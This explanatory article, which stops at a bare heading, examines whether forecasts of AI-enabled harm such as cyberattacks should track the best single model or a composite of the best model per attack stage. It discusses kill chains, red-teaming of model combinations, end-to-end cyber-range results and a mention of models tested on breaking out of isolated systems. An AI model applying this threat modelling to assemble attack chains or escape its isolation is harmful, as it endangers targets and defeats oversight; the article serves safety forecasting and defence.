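# Jagged AI capabilities and the composite best-of-subtask frontier

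## Jagged capabilities, threat chains and hazard thresholds

AI models of similar overall strength can be good at different things. One model may write software well and handle images badly, while another does the reverse. Most users deal with this by choosing a suitable model for each task, but it makes it harder to forecast when AI will make some serious harm, such as a large cyberattack, markedly easier to commit. Such a project has several parts, and an attacker can use a different model for each. A combination of the best available models for each part might be good enough for the whole project before any single model is. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to watch the strongest single model or the combination.

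### Where "jagged" comes from

Researchers call a model "jagged" when it does well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder. The word goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. On 18 realistic tasks that GPT-4 could handle, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The researchers also picked one managerial task that they expected to be beyond GPT-4. On that task, the consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without AI. These figures come from the peer-reviewed version, which *Organization Science* published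 in March 2026.

The consultants knew this kind of work well but still could not easily tell which tasks GPT-4 could do. Tasks that looked equally hard to them fell on both sides of the line between what it could and could not do, so the researchers described the line as jagged. The experiment involved no other AI model. The unevenness was a mismatch between what GPT-4 could do and what people expected from the look of a task.

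A year later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the related phrase "jagged intelligence", according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026). He too meant uneven by human standards. Some later writers use the term more broadly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also applies it to findings that larger models may do worse than smaller ones on certain tests, that accuracy can fall when a model reasons for longer, and that performance can collapse as problems get harder. The original sense is the useful one for forecasting threats. A model's scores on different subtasks form its capability profile, and the profile is jagged if some scores are high and others low compared with a stated baseline.

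### Putting a number on it

In January 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from a list of tasks and a human comparison group, which may be ordinary adults or experts. For each task they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread:

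z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person in the comparison group. Models can be so far ahead of people at some tasks that a single result would outweigh all the others, so Morris and colleagues clip the values. With a limit of 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The clipped values make up the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index. An index of zero means the clipped value is the same for every task, which can happen even if the model is much worse than people at all of them.

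The worked example uses two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). Humans averaged 6.24 on the mathematics, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of 1.99. Humans averaged 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. The index is the standard deviation of these two z-scores, which is half the distance between them, or 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 on the same tests, so its index is 0.91. Its profile is more even because it improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles.

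Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate their method. Two benchmarks are too few to show that Gemini models are getting smoother in general. The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues treat the people who sat the mathematics test as experts. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would presumably have had higher mathematics scores and looked more jagged. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a different scale, which places each system by the percentage of people it outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties.

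### Uneven compared with people, or different from each other

All of these measures compare a model with humans. Whether a combination of models beats its best member depends on how the models compare with each other, which cannot be inferred from a jaggedness index.

Some invented numbers make this plain. Suppose that a harmful project needs three subtasks, and that on each of them people average 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Models A and B have the same strengths and the same weakness:

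| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 75 | 30 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 25 |
| Best score available | 85 | 75 | 30 |

Now keep Model A and replace B with Model C, which is weak where A is strong:

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 75 | 30 |
| Model C | 30 | 75 | 85 |
| Best score available | 85 | 75 | 85 |

A, B and C all have a jaggedness index of 1.2. Adding B to A gains nothing, because A already leads B on every subtask, and the best score on the third subtask stays at 30. Adding C instead raises the weakest score from 30 to 75. If the scores are percentage chances of completing each subtask, and those chances are independent, A and C each have a 19% chance of completing all three alone. Together they have a 54% chance, provided nothing goes wrong when one model hands unfinished work to the other.

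So a weakness that all models share is also a weakness of the combination, however many models there are. A large gap in overall strength between models doesn't help either. If B had scored 10 at everything, the bottom row of its table would be the same. The combination outperforms the best single model only when different models lead at different subtasks.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026), a short personal essay, presents a toy model with the same arithmetic. It assigns each task to whichever is better at it, a human or an AI, and multiplies the productivity achieved at each task. Replacing the human with a second AI gives the A-and-C table. Coey assumes that splitting up the work takes little effort, but notes that some jobs are too messy to split cleanly. The worker then has to hand over whole bundles of tasks, and a bundle that mixes a model's best and worst tasks brings little gain.

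One recent study found that real models share much of their unevenness. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions and estimated each system's level on eight broad abilities, using a logarithmic scale. The systems' overall averages ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7, but the differences between abilities were far larger. The six systems together averaged 5.59 on semantic memory (roughly, knowledge of facts) and 0.29 on object permanence (keeping track of objects when they are out of sight). All six profiles had much the same shape, with knowledge, language and social understanding at the top and planning and reasoning about objects at the bottom.

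There were also real differences between the systems, but most would give a combination of them no advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning against 2.37 for the runner-up, but it was also the strongest system overall, so a user who already had it would gain nothing on planning from the other five. On the ability that Prunty and colleagues call information integration and control, the weaker Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5.06 to 4.90, but that lead may not be real because the typical uncertainty on those estimates was about 0.4.

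This is decent evidence that the two kinds of unevenness can occur separately in practice, but weaker evidence about threats. Six systems from two developers are a small sample, and several of them were small, cheap models. Some of the low scores are also not very reliable, because most of the questions that tested object permanence tested something else as well. The eight abilities are general mental faculties, which are very different from the stages of an attack.

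### Threat chains

Security analysts have long divided attacks into stages. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) wrote of "intrusion kill chains" in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, and the American defence company Lockheed Martin developed the idea into a framework called the Cyber Kill Chain, which has seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes these as a chain because an adversary "must complete" them all to reach a goal. As The CyberWire explains, defenders can therefore stop an attack by blocking it at any one stage.

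A more detailed public framework is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' known behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains. It sorts that behaviour by the attacker's goal at the time, which it calls a tactic. The tactics for attacks on company and government networks are:

- reconnaissance, resource development and initial access
- execution, persistence and privilege escalation
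- stealth, defense impairment and credential access
- discovery, lateral movement and collection
- command and control, exfiltration and impact

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics in the October release. Older papers list 14 because MITRE only split the "defense evasion" tactic into stealth and defense impairment in April.

A threat chain is a sequence of subtasks that must all succeed for a harmful project to succeed. ATT&CK supplies good names for the stages, but it is not itself a threat chain. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the tactics have no fixed order and that a single intrusion may not involve all of them. To build a threat chain, an evaluator has to choose a particular kind of attack and decide which stages it requires. Including a stage that attackers can skip and that models are bad at makes every model look safer in the forecast than it is, while leaving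 out a necessary stage makes the danger look closer than it is.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack chains, including phishing and malware. They used records of past breaches and expert estimates to look for bottlenecks in each chain, meaning the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. A bottleneck that no model can ease limits a combination of models as much as it limits a single model. The researchers also found that existing tests paid much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities but often neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. Adding up the best scores along a chain requires a score for every stage, and in 2025 some stages had hardly any tests.

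### Hazard thresholds and the two frontiers

A hazard threshold is the level of capability at which a developer, evaluator or regulator judges that serious harm becomes markedly easier. Leading developers set these thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Morris and colleagues cite the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which the companies use to watch for critical levels of capability in areas such as cyberattack and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An outside evaluator or a government can set a different threshold, because the choice depends on a judgement about risk as well as on test scores.

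The choice of threshold can determine whether combining models makes any difference. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is a score of 60 on all three subtasks. Models A and C each fall short, but their combination passes. At 80, the combination also falls short because its best score on the second subtask is 75. At 30, each model passes on its own. The result also depends on the attacker, since a person who can already do the third subtask needs a model only for the other two. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much cheaper AI makes each stage of an attack instead, because defenders can tell little from a test score alone about what to protect first.

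The single-model frontier is the best performance on the whole chain that any one model has reached by a given date. The composite is a hypothetical system that uses the best available model for each subtask. Its calculated score can never be lower than the single-model frontier, because using one model for every subtask is one of the possible combinations. However, that score combines results from separate tests, and the models may never have been made to work together.

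The composite and the best single model each have a crossing date, the first date on which they reach the hazard threshold. The composite lead is the time between these dates. A forecaster who tracks only single models will warn too late if the lead is long, while one who tracks the composite will warn too early if the models can't be combined in practice. The lead may also be too short to matter because a general factor, a single dimension that explains most of the differences between models' scores, raises performance on every subtask at about the same time. Researchers already summarize models' capabilities in single numbers, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, although *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that any such index hides how a model's capabilities vary. The three views disagree about whether a forecast of dangerous capability should use the composite's crossing date, the first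 single model's, or either one because they will nearly coincide.

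## The case for forecasting the best available model at each subtask

A person who wants to do harm with AI has no reason to use only one developer's models. Public safety therefore depends on what all the accessible models can do together. A forecaster who follows single models is tracking a limit that misusers can get past by combining models.

The argument assumes that misusers can access several models and combine the models' work, which only evidence about real misusers can settle. It doesn't require any model to be dangerous on its own or far ahead of the rest.

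### Who argues for looking at combinations

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that people can misuse a combination of models much more successfully than either model alone, even when each model is safe by itself. They conclude that testing models one at a time is inadequate, and that red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) should extend beyond single models. The result strongly supports examining combinations. It gives weaker support to the narrower claim that different models are best at different stages of an attack, because a model's safety depends on which requests it refuses as well as on what it can do.

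In *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument that examining a model alone cannot settle most questions about misuse. A phishing email, for example, can read like any other email with a deadline and a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. They think red teams gain nothing by asking whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want red teams to find out what adversaries can do with the best current AI, so that defenders get early warning if, say, it becomes able to automate a complex attack chain.

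Narayanan and Kapoor also want outside parties to lead this work. A developer that built the most powerful attack system it could might discover that its model was useful for hacking and that it couldn't prevent this, so it is better off not finding out. Developers presumably have even less reason to investigate what their model adds to a competitor's. Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose the composite as a forecasting method, and they would put most defences outside the models. But they want red teams to track the frontier of what adversaries can do, which is much closer to the composite than to any one model's score.

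European regulation goes a small way in this direction. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, including help with cyberattacks. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the framework also encourages them to consider how malicious actors might use a model alongside other agents. But each provider still assesses its own model, so all of them could comply without anyone assessing what the models on the market can do together.

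*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) also makes the argument formally, proving that two AI agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability may be able to reach it together. In the smallest case, the forbidden capability requires two others at the same time, and each agent has a different one of those two. This can't happen if every capability depends on just one other, because then any capability the pair can reach is one that at least one of the agents could already reach alone. The result therefore depends on joint requirements, and a threat chain has many of them because all its subtasks must succeed.

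According to the paper, the mathematics is minimal, and what matters is its consequence, that checking the parts of a system one by one guarantees nothing about the whole. This refutes the claim that a set of individually safe models must be safe together. It doesn't help a forecaster much, because estimating how often combinations cross a threshold before any single model does, and by how long, requires dates.

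### Why the composite never crosses later

Let T(m, s) be the date on which model line m reaches the required level on subtask s. Developers replace their models every few months, so it is simplest to treat all of a developer's models as one line and assume that each new model keeps the abilities of the old ones.

The composite can do a subtask as soon as any developer's model can, which is the earliest of the dates for that subtask. It crosses the hazard threshold when the last subtask is covered. A single developer crosses when its own model reaches the last subtask, and the first single model's crossing date is the earliest of these across developers. In symbols:

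composite's crossing date = max over s of [ min over m of T(m, s) ]

first single model's crossing date = min over m of [ max over s of T(m, s) ]

The composite reaches all the subtasks no later than the first single developer does. It only requires that at least one developer has reached each subtask, and this is true once a single developer has reached them all.

Mathematicians call this the max-min inequality. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), which uses it to analyse optimisation problems, notes that it holds without any assumptions about the function or the sets involved. For a forecaster, this means the order of the two dates doesn't depend on how many models there are, how fast they improve or whether their skills are related.

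Here is an invented example with three developers and three subtasks, where 2026.5 means the middle of 2026:

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2026.0 | 2027.5 | 2027.0 | 2027.5 |
| Developer B | 2027.0 | 2026.5 | 2028.0 | 2028.0 |
| Developer C | 2028.0 | 2027.5 | 2026.5 | 2028.0 |
| Composite | 2026.0 | 2026.5 | 2026.5 | 2026.5 |

The composite crosses the threshold in mid-2026. Developer A, the first to cross alone, does so in mid-2027, so the composite lead is one year. When the composite crosses, each developer's best model has reached the required level on only one of the three subtasks. All three companies could test their models carefully, publish accurate results and report that they were far below the threshold, and they could keep reporting that they were below it for another year.

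The two dates are equal when a single developer has reached every subtask by the composite's crossing date, even if it wasn't the first to reach each one. Suppose the third subtask is much harder than in the table, so that A reaches it in 2029.0, B in 2030.0 and C in 2029.5. The composite then crosses in 2029.0, and by that date A can do all three subtasks alone. B was still a year ahead of A on the second subtask, but that lead didn't help the misuser, because no model could do the third subtask before 2029.0.

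In this changed table, A's date for the third subtask is both the latest in its row and the earliest in its column. An entry like this is called a saddle point, and the two crossing dates are equal if and only if the table has one. *Mathematics of Data Science* gives the corresponding condition for optimisation problems.

So it isn't enough for different developers to lead on different subtasks, because the leads that matter are on the subtasks that models master last. If one stage of an attack is far harder than the others, the developer that finally masters it may well have mastered the rest already. This is a real restriction on the view, because Google DeepMind researchers who analysed typical attack chains expected to find such bottlenecks.

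The assumption that new models keep old abilities tends to understate the lead. If a developer's new model gets worse at something, the date when a single model can do everything gets later, but a misuser who still has access to the old model keeps the ability. Measurement error has the opposite effect, because the earliest of several noisy date estimates tends to be too early.

### The same example with success rates

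Models rarely go from never managing a subtask to always managing it, so a forecaster may prefer to work with probabilities. Suppose that on some date the three developers' models have these chances of success:

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 16% |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Composite | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 57.6% |

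The last column is the product of the three chances. If the hazard threshold is a 50% chance of completing the whole chain, only the composite meets it, and every single model has less than a 25% chance.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the subtasks are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Real attacks probably don't meet this assumption, because a badly defended target is easier at every stage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a group led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in which the attacker must succeed at every step. They asked experts to estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, and these conditional chances can be multiplied without assuming independence. A forecaster who works directly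 from benchmark scores doesn't have these conditional chances.

In the example above, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the subtasks are independent. Models A, B and C each complete their worst subtask 40% of the time, and none can complete the whole chain more often than that. The composite fails at the three subtasks 10%, 20% and 20% of the time, so it completes the chain at least 50% of the time, even if these failures never coincide. The assumption that models keep their separate scores when they work on each other's output is more fragile. If the subtasks are independent, a 7% loss at each of the two hand-offs would bring the composite below the 50% threshold.

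In this example, the composite also changes how a new release is judged. The AI Snake Oil essay recommends assessing a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. Suppose A and B are already available and together complete the chain 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). When C is released, it tests as no more capable than B and slightly less capable than A, yet it raises the composite to 57.6%, which is above the threshold.

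Suppose a fourth developer releases Model D, which scores 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5. D completes the whole chain about 30% of the time, far more often than any of the others, so a test of single models would rank it as the most dangerous. But it isn't the best at any subtask, so it adds nothing to the composite. Someone who gives more weight to the difficulty of combining models will think the composite understates the danger of D, since D can do alone what otherwise takes several models. Still, a regulator who looked only at whole-chain scores would worry about D and overlook C, even though C is the release that matters on this view.

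Forecasters sometimes build composites without intending to. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate the risk from attackers with access to "an AI with the current best capabilities". They used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. Their Cybench score came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55% of the tasks it attempted. Their BountyBench score, 12.5%, came from OpenAI's Codex CLI running the o3 model. They used one benchmark or the other for each factor in their risk models. The hypothetical attacker's AI therefore combined the capabilities of an Anthropic system and an OpenAI system, although the report describes it as one system.

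Murray and colleagues mixed the two companies' models because, as they point out, the BountyBench leaderboard had no results for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have come first on both benchmarks, so the mix doesn't show that the companies' models had different strengths. Anyone who takes the best published score on each benchmark is doing the same thing, and it is better to do it knowingly, with a separate estimate for the best single model.

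### What makes the advantage large or small

Computer scientists make a very similar comparison when they choose between algorithms. Many hard problems, such as planning and logic puzzles, can be solved by several programs, and the fastest program varies from puzzle to puzzle. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) compares the "single best solver", the program with the best overall performance, with the "virtual best solver", an imaginary system that always picks the best program for each puzzle. According to the paper, the gains from choosing well should be large if the programs have complementary strengths and if it takes little computation to find clues to which program suits which puzzle.

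The virtual best solver is a reference point that nobody expects to match. As *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) explains, it makes perfect choices without any overhead, and the organisers score real systems by how much of the gap between the single best and the virtual best they close. The composite is a similar idealisation, but it assigns one fixed model to each subtask, while the virtual best solver chooses again for every puzzle. A misuser who can see that one model has failed and try another may also do better than the composite. Murray and colleagues give the standard formula for the probability that at least one of two independent methods succeeds, P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). By this formula, a misuser who tries a model that succeeds 80% of the time, then falls back on one that succeeds 50% of the time, has a 90% chance of success.

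A forecaster can use a simple statistical model to estimate roughly how big an advantage to expect. Suppose there are n models of equal overall strength and S subtasks. A model's log score on a subtask is the natural logarithm of its success rate, so multiplying success rates along the chain becomes adding log scores. Suppose also that each log score is the average for that subtask plus a deviation, and that the deviations are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.2, a model one standard deviation above average succeeds about 22% more often than an average one, for instance 61% of the time instead of 50%.

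The calculation also needs c, the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (Michelen, 2019) lists exact expressions for c at small n, which equal 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.16 for five, to two decimal places.

The composite takes the largest deviation on every subtask, so on average its total is S × σ × c above that of an average model. A single model has to take its bad subtasks with its good ones, and these partly cancel. The sum of its S deviations has a standard deviation of only √S × σ, and the best of the n models is on average √S × σ × c above the average. Subtracting one from the other gives

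log of the composite's advantage = σ × c × (S − √S)

With five models, nine subtasks and a σ of 0.2, the composite's log probability of completing the chain is 9 × 0.2 × 1.16 = 2.09 above the average model's, and the best single model's is 3 × 0.2 × 1.16 = 0.70 above it. Exponentiating these differences shows that the composite completes the chain about eight times as often as an average model, and the best single model about twice as often. The composite therefore completes it about four times as often as the best single model.

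Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Models | Subtasks | Spread (σ) | Composite's advantage over the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0.2 | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 9 | 0.2 | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 16 | 0.2 | 16 times |
| 5 | 9 | 0.1 | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 9 | 0.4 | 16 times |

The composite's advantage over the best single model depends strongly on the number of subtasks. With one subtask there is no advantage, since the best model for the subtask is also the best for the chain. With three the advantage is small, and with sixteen it is very large. This should make a forecaster cautious, because the number of subtasks is partly the evaluator's choice. Splitting one stage into four doesn't make an attack easier, and it should raise the calculated advantage only if models' strengths really vary between the four parts.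 An evaluator who merely assumes that they vary will calculate a large composite lead with no evidence for it.

The spread matters just as much, since doubling σ squares the advantage, from four to sixteen. The number of models has less effect, because the largest of n draws grows very slowly with n. Michelen gives the rate for large n as √(2 log n). Going from five models to ten raises c from 1.16 to 1.54, and a hundred models would only bring it to about 2.5. A few capable developers with different strengths are therefore enough to create most of the effect.

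All these figures assume that the deviations are independent, which is the most favourable case. If models share their strengths and weaknesses, there is less to gain by choosing between them. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random networks, quotes Slepian's lemma, which says that if the differences between a set of normal variables shrink, the expected value of the largest can't go up. Suppose that three-quarters of the variance in the deviations on each subtask is common to all five models. The spread between models then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the advantage falls from four times to two. The six Google and OpenAI systems that Prunty and colleagues tested had much the same profile, so shared weaknesses are a serious possibility.

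A second kind of correlation has an even larger effect. A model that is good at one subtask may tend to be good at the others too. If the correlation between any two subtasks is 0.5, the composite's advantage over the best single model drops to about 1.7 times. At a correlation of 1, the same model leads on every subtask and the advantage disappears. A forecaster therefore can't use the overall spread of leaderboard scores as σ in the formula. σ should be the spread that remains after removing what all the models have in common and how good each model is in general.

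The approximation also breaks down near perfect scores, because a success rate can't go above 100%. Suppose the average model succeeds at each of the nine subtasks 95% of the time. The approximation then puts the best of five 0.23 higher in log score on average, which raises the success rate by about 26%, to an impossible 120%. It also predicts that combining the best models would complete the chain eight times as often, but the average model already completes it 63% of the time, so even doubling that rate is impossible. With a σ of 0.2, the problem becomes serious once average success rates pass about 80%. Measuring the spread in log-odds avoids impossible values, because the same step adds less as the rate approaches 100%. A step of 0.2 takes a model from 50% to 55%, but from 95% only to 96%.

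When average success rates are low, the formula works well but the composite's advantage may not matter. At 50% per subtask, the best single model completes all nine about 0.4% of the time and the composite about 1.6%. The composite's rate is four times higher, but both would fall well short of most thresholds. At 70% per subtask, the formula gives 8% for the best single model and 33% for the composite. The composite's true figure would be somewhat lower because a few scores would hit the ceiling, but a threshold could still easily fall between the two. The choice between the forecasts therefore matters most when models are fairly good at every subtask but reliable at few of them.

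How much time a multiple like this represents depends on how quickly the single model's success rate doubles. Suppose the threshold is a 20% chance of completing the chain, the composite has just reached it, and the best single model is at 5%. The single model's success rate needs to double twice. If that rate doubles every six months, the composite's lead is a year, as in the example with the three developers. If it doubles every two months, the lead is only four months, although the models' strengths differ by just as much.

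## The case for judging each model by itself

No company makes the composite or can hold it back. A developer can delay its own model, restrict who uses it or train it to refuse harmful requests, but it can't control its competitors' releases. On this view, an assessment should cover one model together with the tools it can use, such as a web browser or a command line, and a forecast should predict when a single model with its tools will first reach the hazard threshold.

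Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, rests partly on this reasoning. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risk acceptably low whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it couldn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic feared that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

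Anthropic accepts a premise of the composite view when it writes that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It disagrees only about what one company can promise. Its argument therefore settles who has to act but leaves open what they should consider before acting. A company that controls only its own release can still assess what that release will add to the models already on the market.

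It would have trouble finding out, though. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing a version of each model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task). OpenAI presumably has no such version of Anthropic's models, so if it tested the two companies' models together, a failure might mean only that Anthropic's model had refused. It also couldn't include models that competitors had finished but not released.

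A composite also leaves no developer clearly responsible. In the three-model probability example, A, B and C together complete the chain 57.6% of the time, which is above the 50% threshold. Without A the figure is 32%, and without B or without C it is 36%, so all three are needed to cross the threshold. If C is released last, it adds 21.6 percentage points. If A is released last, it adds 25.6 points, and C's developer isn't responsible for crossing the threshold. A rule against completing the composite would therefore penalize whichever company released last, even if its model was no more dangerous than the others.

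### Running the whole chain

The other main reason to judge each model by itself is that evaluators can run a single model on the whole task. A test of a separate subtask usually starts the model from a prepared position, with the evaluator supplying what the earlier stages would have produced. In an end-to-end test, the model has to work with its own earlier results, including its mistakes, remember what it has found, choose what to do next and notice when an approach has failed. The composite's score is calculated from subtask results, so it doesn't measure how well a system does these things.

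Small losses in reliability at each step matter a great deal in a long chain. Suppose a model completes each of 32 independent steps 97% of the time when tested on each separately. Its chance of completing all of them is then 38%. If working from its own imperfect results lowers each rate to 96%, the chance falls to 27%. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a model with access to the whole network may return to an earlier step or find a route that the separate tests don't allow.

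The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs an end-to-end test of this kind, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the steps on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These two results are in different units, and the average number of steps is easy to misread. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that a run ends at its first failure. A model that averages 16 steps would then finish about one run in five. But a model that always gets stuck at step 17 also averages 16 steps and never finishes. Mythos Preview was the first to finish, which suggests that Opus 4.6 was closer to the second pattern, with a few hard steps stopping most of its runs. A forecaster who treated "halfway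 through" as a rough probability of finishing would have missed the effect of those hard steps.

Three completions in ten attempts are also weak evidence about the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If the hazard threshold is that a model can complete the attack at all, Mythos Preview crossed it. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, as in the invented example, ten attempts are too few to show whether it did. A simulated network may also lack obstacles that a real attacker would face, especially people who notice the attack and respond.

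Even so, an observed completion is much better evidence than a product of subtask scores, because it doesn't require assuming that the steps are independent or guessing what the model loses between them. It also gives the single-model view a date on which a real system did the whole task, which the composite view lacks.

But it doesn't show that evaluators should test only single models. They could put a combination of models through the same 32 steps, and the result would reflect any difficulty in combining them. Until they do, poor results from each model on its own don't set an upper limit on what a combination could achieve. The April completions also came too late for anyone who wanted warning before a system could finish the attack. Whether a combination of earlier models could have finished it sooner is a separate question about older data.

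### What the frameworks assess

Most official and company guidance takes the single-model view, at least in its basic design. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. One element they share is a set of capability thresholds, which are the developers' own versions of the hazard threshold.

OpenAI applies its framework to new or changed deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold. These include every frontier model it plans to release, autonomous systems that are a substantial advance, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance when OpenAI publishes their weights. OpenAI includes tools and scaffolds in the assessment but doesn't mention testing competitors' models.

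Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also uses the frontier model as the unit of assessment. The company compares each model with what it calls Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments combine a systematic search for risks, an analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

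The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also works model by model. Under the 2025 text, a provider of a model with systemic risk prepares a safety and security report on that model for the EU's AI Office. The Act identifies such models partly by how much computation was used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for its legal duties, therefore depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike its Preparedness Framework. A composite has no training run of its own, so these thresholds can't apply to it.

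The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes much the same approach in its voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST asks a developer to work out how people might misuse its model and to manage that risk before and after release.

Anthropic is a partial exception, because it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It analyses each model but can group similar ones together. Its threshold for automated AI research also depends on whether "our models", in the plural, could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. OpenAI does something similar in its security work. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems in which it trains them.

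So these companies are willing to consider several models together when they own them all. Developers limit their assessments partly because of what they can access and what they are responsible for, and a forecaster can't infer from those limits where the danger stops.

### Thresholds for part of a chain

Whether models are assessed individually or together matters less when a threshold covers only part of a project. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattack if it removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating a complete operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities is also enough, so a model could cross the threshold without being able to carry out every stage of an attack.

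The "Critical" threshold involves a similar choice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding is about one model with its tools, and it concerns the hardest part of many attacks more than the whole sequence.

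If a threshold covers a single subtask, the composite reaches it no earlier than the best single model. A developer that sets its threshold at the main bottleneck therefore gets much of the early warning a composite would give, without combining results from different models. This is probably the best practical argument for the single-model view. The approach depends on picking the right bottleneck, and it works less well if several stages are about equally hard and different models are the first to succeed at them.

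Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons comes closer to covering the whole chain. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to complete such a project, from design to deployment, without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. If models had different strengths, a composite could be well ahead of any single model here. The policy's main table has no separate row for cyberattacks, so the results from the 32-step test don't correspond to any threshold in it.

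Neither kind of threshold is as definite as it may sound. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It was assessing a single model that it had built itself. Assessing several companies' models would be harder, but assessing one is already imprecise.

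### How other developers' models count

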